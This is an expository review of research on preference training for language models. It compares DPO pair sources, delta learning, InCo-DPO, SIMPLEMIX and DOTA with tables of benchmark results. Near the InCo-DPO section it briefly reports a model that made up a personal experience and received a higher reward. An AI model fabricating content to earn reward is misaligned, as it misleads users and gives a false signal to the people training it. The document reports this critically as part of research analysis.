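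The cancellation holds only on average over many samples, and only while the samples are fresh. In self-play fine-tuning, they are stale by the end of each round. A judge also prevents the cancellation. If training rejects the peroxide answer only when a better one is available, the rejected answers no longer follow the policy's distribution, and the negative gradient carries information about which answers are bad. The theorem is therefore consistent with the controlled comparisons, where the negative gradient helped. The assumption of a small β is also stricter than it looks, because the weight depends on β times the gap between the log-ratios, and that gap can become large during training.

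Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that has gone through SFT but not preference training. With UltraFeedback prompts, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 37.6% after online DPO with fixed chosen answers and 35.8% after SFT on the same answers. Across five tests and two datasets, online DPO scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, usually by less than half a point.

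In another of their comparisons, rejecting a known bad answer from another model worked better on most tests than rejecting an unjudged answer from the model being trained. They paired the same chosen answers with the worst of five answers from other models. The win rate was slightly lower, at 36.5%, but the other four scores were higher. IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 74.5 to 77.4, and TruthfulQA rose from 58.0 to 62.2.

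### Varying one answer at a time

For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked the answers as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then varied either the chosen or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
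|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 |

Replacing the best chosen answers with low-quality ones lowered the win rate by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected answers with high-quality ones lowered it by only 2.9. By this measure, the chosen answer matters more than the rejected one.

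The difference is smaller on the other tests. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the same two changes lowered the score by 3.4 and 2.3 points, and on IFEval the change in the rejected answers lowered the score slightly more than the other change did. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the rejected answers improve, but the win rate and the MMLU and IFEval scores all fell at every step.

A better chosen answer also widens the gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues ran another experiment to separate the two effects. When they kept the gap in reward score at about 3.5 and raised the average score of the chosen answers by 2.2, the win rate rose from 24.3% to 33.0%. When they kept the chosen answers the same and swapped the rejected ones to widen the gap from 1.9 to 3.5, the win rate rose only from 31.6% to 33.0%. This is their best evidence that the gap itself adds little.

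### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to keep only answers from models that ranked clearly below Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in Chatbot Arena, then trained that model and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the 8B model's average over eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, since it was learning to imitate weaker answers. DPO on the same pairs raised the average to 64.5. For the 3B model, SFT lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0 and DPO raised it to 59.0.

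They call this delta learning, after the difference in quality between the two answers. To isolate it, they defined quality as the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 such sections on average, and most of the training answers had only two or three.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
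| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

DPO taught the model that more sections are better, rather than that three is the right number. The danger of such training is that it can push a model far past what people want. Here the model ended up writing 81 sections and turning nearly every word into a heading, although the preference was only for three sections over two.

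Another experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen ones and answers from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the rejected ones. No judge checked the labels, so some of the rejected answers were probably better. The average score still rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Using SFT on the model's own answers instead lowered it to 62.7, and swapping the labels, so that training always rejected the model's own answers, lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small, but all are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

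Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open model with a published training recipe. GPT-4o had scored the answers in the original preference data, which came from models with up to 72 billion parameters. In the simplified recipe, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct writes every chosen answer and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct writes every rejected one, so the labels are based only on model size. Tülu-3-8B-SFT trained with this recipe matched Tülu 3's performance on a suite of 11 tests, even though the 3-billion-parameter model was no stronger than the model being trained.

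### How far the two results conflict

Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better answers after DPO than the chosen ones. Their own formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss allows exactly that, however. If the chosen answers follow a distribution π_w and the rejected ones independently follow π_l, the optimal policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( π_w(y) / π_l(y) )^(1/β)

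Chen and colleagues' formula for self-play fine-tuning is the special case in which the reference model writes the rejected answers. In general, an answer becomes more likely if it is more common among the chosen answers than the rejected ones, even if it is rare in both.

Suppose the model advises testing an inside seam in half its answers about the wine stain. The table shows how often it would give this advice after exact minimisation, for different sources of chosen and rejected answers.

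| Advice among chosen answers | Advice among rejected answers | After SFT on chosen | After DPO, β = 1 | After DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 30% | 63% | 99.5% |
| 50% (the model's own) | 20% | 50% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 50% (the model's own) | 30% | 30% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 50% (the model's own) | 90% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The first row shows delta learning. Both the chosen and rejected answers give the advice less often than the model does, yet DPO makes the model give it more often. With β = 0.1 it overshoots, much as it did with the headings. The third row uses the same chosen answers but rejects the model's own, and training makes the model worse. Weak chosen answers can therefore help or harm, depending on which answers are rejected.

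The theory in the two papers is compatible because Pan and colleagues' theorem about SFT covers rejected answers from the current policy, whereas Geng and colleagues' main recipe takes them from a weaker model. The formula also shows that DPO amplifies every difference between the sources. If the 3-billion-parameter model writes longer answers than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the model being trained learns to write longer answers as well as better ones.

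Geng and colleagues analyze a much simpler model, logistic regression, in which a student learns to prefer a weak teacher's labels to those of an even weaker one. They prove that, with high probability, this can improve a student that is already strong, because the difference between the teachers still points in the right direction even though each may be misleading on its own.

The experiments are harder to reconcile. Geng and colleagues find that once the chosen answers are not much worse than the model's own, performance depends mainly on the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and found that the quality of the chosen answers made a large difference even when the gap stayed the same. Some of their low-quality chosen answers may have been too far below the model's own for Geng and colleagues' finding to apply. The measures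 also differ. The advantage of good chosen answers was largest on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues averaged over tests of mathematics, knowledge and other abilities. A developer who wants a better chatbot has more reason to look for excellent chosen answers than one who wants to preserve general ability at low cost.

### Continuing a stronger model's opening

A stronger model can supply better answers, but its wording may be unlike the policy's. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this mismatch with a consistency weight. For each token in an answer, it divides the probability the policy gives that token by the average probability of tokens the policy would sample at that point. The weight is the geometric mean of these ratios.

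If the policy gives "blot" a probability of 60%, "rinse" 30% and "soak" 10%, its own samples have an average probability of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. An answer that begins with "soak" gets a ratio of 0.1/0.46, or 0.22, for that token, while one that begins with "blot" gets 1.3. The policy's own answers usually have a weight above 0.9, and answers from other models usually have a weight below 0.6.

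Wang and colleagues first compared pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with pairs generated by the model being trained. For each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst of five answers from the same source. A Mistral-7B model with little training beyond SFT did clearly better with Qwen's pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, both trained much more extensively, did better with their own. This resembles Sun and colleagues' finding that the better source depends on the model's earlier training, but here the off-policy answers came from a single strong model.

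InCo-DPO tries to combine the advantages of both sources. Qwen writes the first two, four or eight tokens of an answer, and the policy continues from there. The policy does this five times per prompt, and the reward model again picks the best and worst results. The method relies on the fact that a good start usually leads to a good answer. In a test with Llama, the reward for the first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with the reward for the whole answer. (Some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, which inflates this figure.)

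The next table gives the average reward and consistency weight of the training answers, and the length-controlled win rate after DPO.

| Source of the pairs | Llama: reward | Consistency | Win rate | Gemma: reward | Consistency | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 22.6 | – | – | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9 | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 |
| The model itself | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1 | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 |
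| InCo-DPO | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6 | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 |

For Gemma, an opening of a few tokens from Qwen closed about three quarters of the gap in reward and hardly changed the consistency weight. With longer openings, the reward rose slowly after ten tokens and fell after 50, while consistency kept declining.

Part of the gain comes from a lower sampling temperature, which makes the policy choose likely tokens more often. Wang and colleagues used 0.6 for InCo-DPO and 0.8 for the purely self-generated answers. Gemma's win rate with InCo-DPO at 0.8 was 70.6%, so the openings account for about 2.2 of the 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues also searched for the best opening length, which gives the method another small advantage.

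The method also helped with other prompts and other strong models. On prompts from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, Gemma reached 64.0% with the method, compared with 56.7% when trained on its own pairs and 53.0% when trained on Qwen's. Pairs from another large model, Athene-70B, gave only 57.2% on UltraFeedback prompts, but using just the openings of its answers gave 70.1%.

What the model learns is less clear. When the chosen and rejected answers share an opening, the opening's tokens cancel in the DPO update, so training doesn't directly teach the model to begin that way. The benefit must then come from comparing continuations that are better than the model would normally write. In one of the paper's examples, the model declined a request for a specific event when it answered on its own. Given the opening "A few years ago", it described an event in detail and got a higher reward.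 The model made up that experience, so the higher reward doesn't necessarily mean it improved.

Wang and colleagues also had the policy rewrite Qwen's whole answer in its own words. The rewritten answers had as high a reward as Qwen's, but a consistency weight of only 0.68. With DPO, Gemma's win rate was 68.4%, no better than with its own pairs. It rose to 75.7% with weighted preference optimization (WPO), a loss that gives less weight to unlikely answers. That was above the 73.1% for continued openings. How much mismatch a developer can tolerate therefore depends on the loss.

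### Half of the pairs from each source

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) mix on-policy and off-policy pairs without changing the answers in them. They first used DPO to train two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one on pairs from UltraFeedback and the other on pairs of the model's own answers to the same prompts, with the same reward model labelling both sets. They then compared the two trained models on different types of AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

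| Type of prompt | On-policy lead, points of win rate |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.72 |
| Coding | +7.02 |
| Creative writing | −2.85 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.29 |

Li and Khashabi conclude that on-policy pairs suit tasks with verifiable answers, while off-policy pairs suit tasks on which people's tastes differ. Answer length did not explain this pattern. Their conclusion is plausible, because a dataset with answers from many models contains more kinds of poem, for example, than one model would write. But AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts across all task types. If one task type had 80 prompts, the standard error of its win rate could be as high as 5.6 points, so the leads for off-policy data in particular may be noise.

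SIMPLEMIX draws on the two sets with equal probability and runs ordinary DPO on the result. It keeps the number of pairs the same, so the mixture doesn't benefit from extra data. The comparison includes two methods that are more complicated than SIMPLEMIX. HyPO is off-policy DPO with a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples. DPO-Mix-P generates pairs from combinations of the current policy and the SFT model. The table shows length-controlled win rates for two starting models and two preference datasets.

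| | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| Off-policy DPO | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| On-policy DPO | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| HyPO | 18.11 | 18.19 | 27.91 | 27.15 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.25 | 17.75 | 27.79 | 27.11 |
| SIMPLEMIX | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

SIMPLEMIX was best in every column. The abstract gives an average gain of 6.03 points over DPO with a single source and 3.05 points over the more complicated methods, but those figures match the results for Tülu alone. The gains are about 3.0 and 1.8 points for Llama, and about 4.5 and 2.4 averaged over both models.

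Li and Khashabi tested whether the off-policy pairs help simply by adding variety. They made Llama's own answers more varied, either by asking for a different answer each time or by raising the sampling temperature, but this lowered their quality. The win rate was 21.41% with prompting and 26.18% to 26.94% with higher temperatures, compared with 29.41% for the mixture. Variety does not help when the answers are bad, which qualifies Sun and colleagues' advice to start with diverse data.

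Li and Khashabi got better results with equal shares of on-policy and off-policy pairs than with the other ratios they tried, but the best ratio probably depends on how good the off-policy answers are. When they kept only the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest total reward and added the same number of on-policy pairs, performance improved further. Selecting pairs by total reward also worked better than selecting those with the largest difference in reward, except when they kept half the dataset. This supports Pan and colleagues' emphasis on quality over contrast.

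Pan and colleagues found a similar interaction in a smaller test of mixing. When they made 10% of the data on-policy, using rejected answers sampled from the model, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen answers but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Raising the on-policy share to 20% brought no further gain. But the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points with the good chosen answers.

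Their results also help in judging the size of the gains from SIMPLEMIX. Both papers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback prompts and used the same reward model to label answers. Off-policy DPO reached 36.5% in Pan and colleagues' best run but only 14.23% in Li and Khashabi's. Training settings explain some of this difference, and the starting model scored four points higher in Pan and colleagues' tests. But Pan and colleagues also drew on more sources and trained on the best answer they could find for each prompt. A developer with weak off-policy data may gain more by improving its chosen answers than by finding the ideal mixing ratio.

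### What fresh samples cost

Many models can train on the same fixed dataset, but each new model has to generate its own on-policy samples, and in online training it does so every round. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure the computation required in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, using exaFLOPs (EFLOPs), units of 10^18 arithmetic operations. They ran three rounds of online DPO on Llama-3-8B, with a reward model as the judge. Their method, DOTA, selects pairs or questions for training.

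| Questions used in each round | EFLOPs | Tests with set answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all, train on all | 19.80 | 42.43 | 61.95 |
| Answer all, train on a selected 30% | 10.80 | 42.74 | 61.77 |
| Select 30% first, answer only those | 5.97 | 42.79 | 61.88 |
| Answer a random 30% | 5.82 | 39.25 | 57.21 |

The first two rows allow a rough estimate of how much of the compute goes to sampling and labelling. Skipping 70% of the training saved 9.0 EFLOPs, so if selection itself takes little compute, all of the training takes about 12.9 EFLOPs. Generating and labelling answers takes the other 6.9, or 35% of the total. The same calculation gives 42% for Qwen3-4B and 37% for Qwen3-1.7B. The share would be much larger for a method like DICE, which generates 16 answers per prompt and trains on only two.

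Mixing reduces the amount of sampling required. SIMPLEMIX needs fresh answers for only half of its pairs. With InCo-DPO, two samples per prompt worked about as well as five purely self-generated ones, though a much larger model must also write the openings. Delta learning avoids sampling from the policy altogether. Geng and colleagues estimate that generating their data took about 6% of the computation used for the original Tülu 3 data, and they also saved roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o labelling.

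DOTA saves computation by deciding which questions are worth answering. It sorts similar questions into clusters, samples a few from each, and goes back most often to the clusters with the highest average value of

log π(rejected) − log π(chosen)

Zhang and colleagues measure how much higher a likelihood the model assigns to the rejected answer than to the chosen one, and they take a large difference as a sign that there is much to learn from the pair. A bonus for rarely sampled clusters keeps the data varied. Their mathematical argument for the measure is weak. They show that the training gradient is roughly proportional to the gradient of this difference, but a large difference need not have a large gradient. Longer answers also tend to have lower likelihoods, so the measure tends to be higher for pairs with a long chosen answer and a short rejected one.

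The measure would also give a high value to a good answer that the model writes readily and the judge mistakenly rejects, so DOTA may preferentially select mislabelled pairs. Zhang and colleagues' test with a weaker reward model provides some reassurance. Averaged over three models, DOTA beat random selection on open-ended tests by 4.1 points with either reward model.
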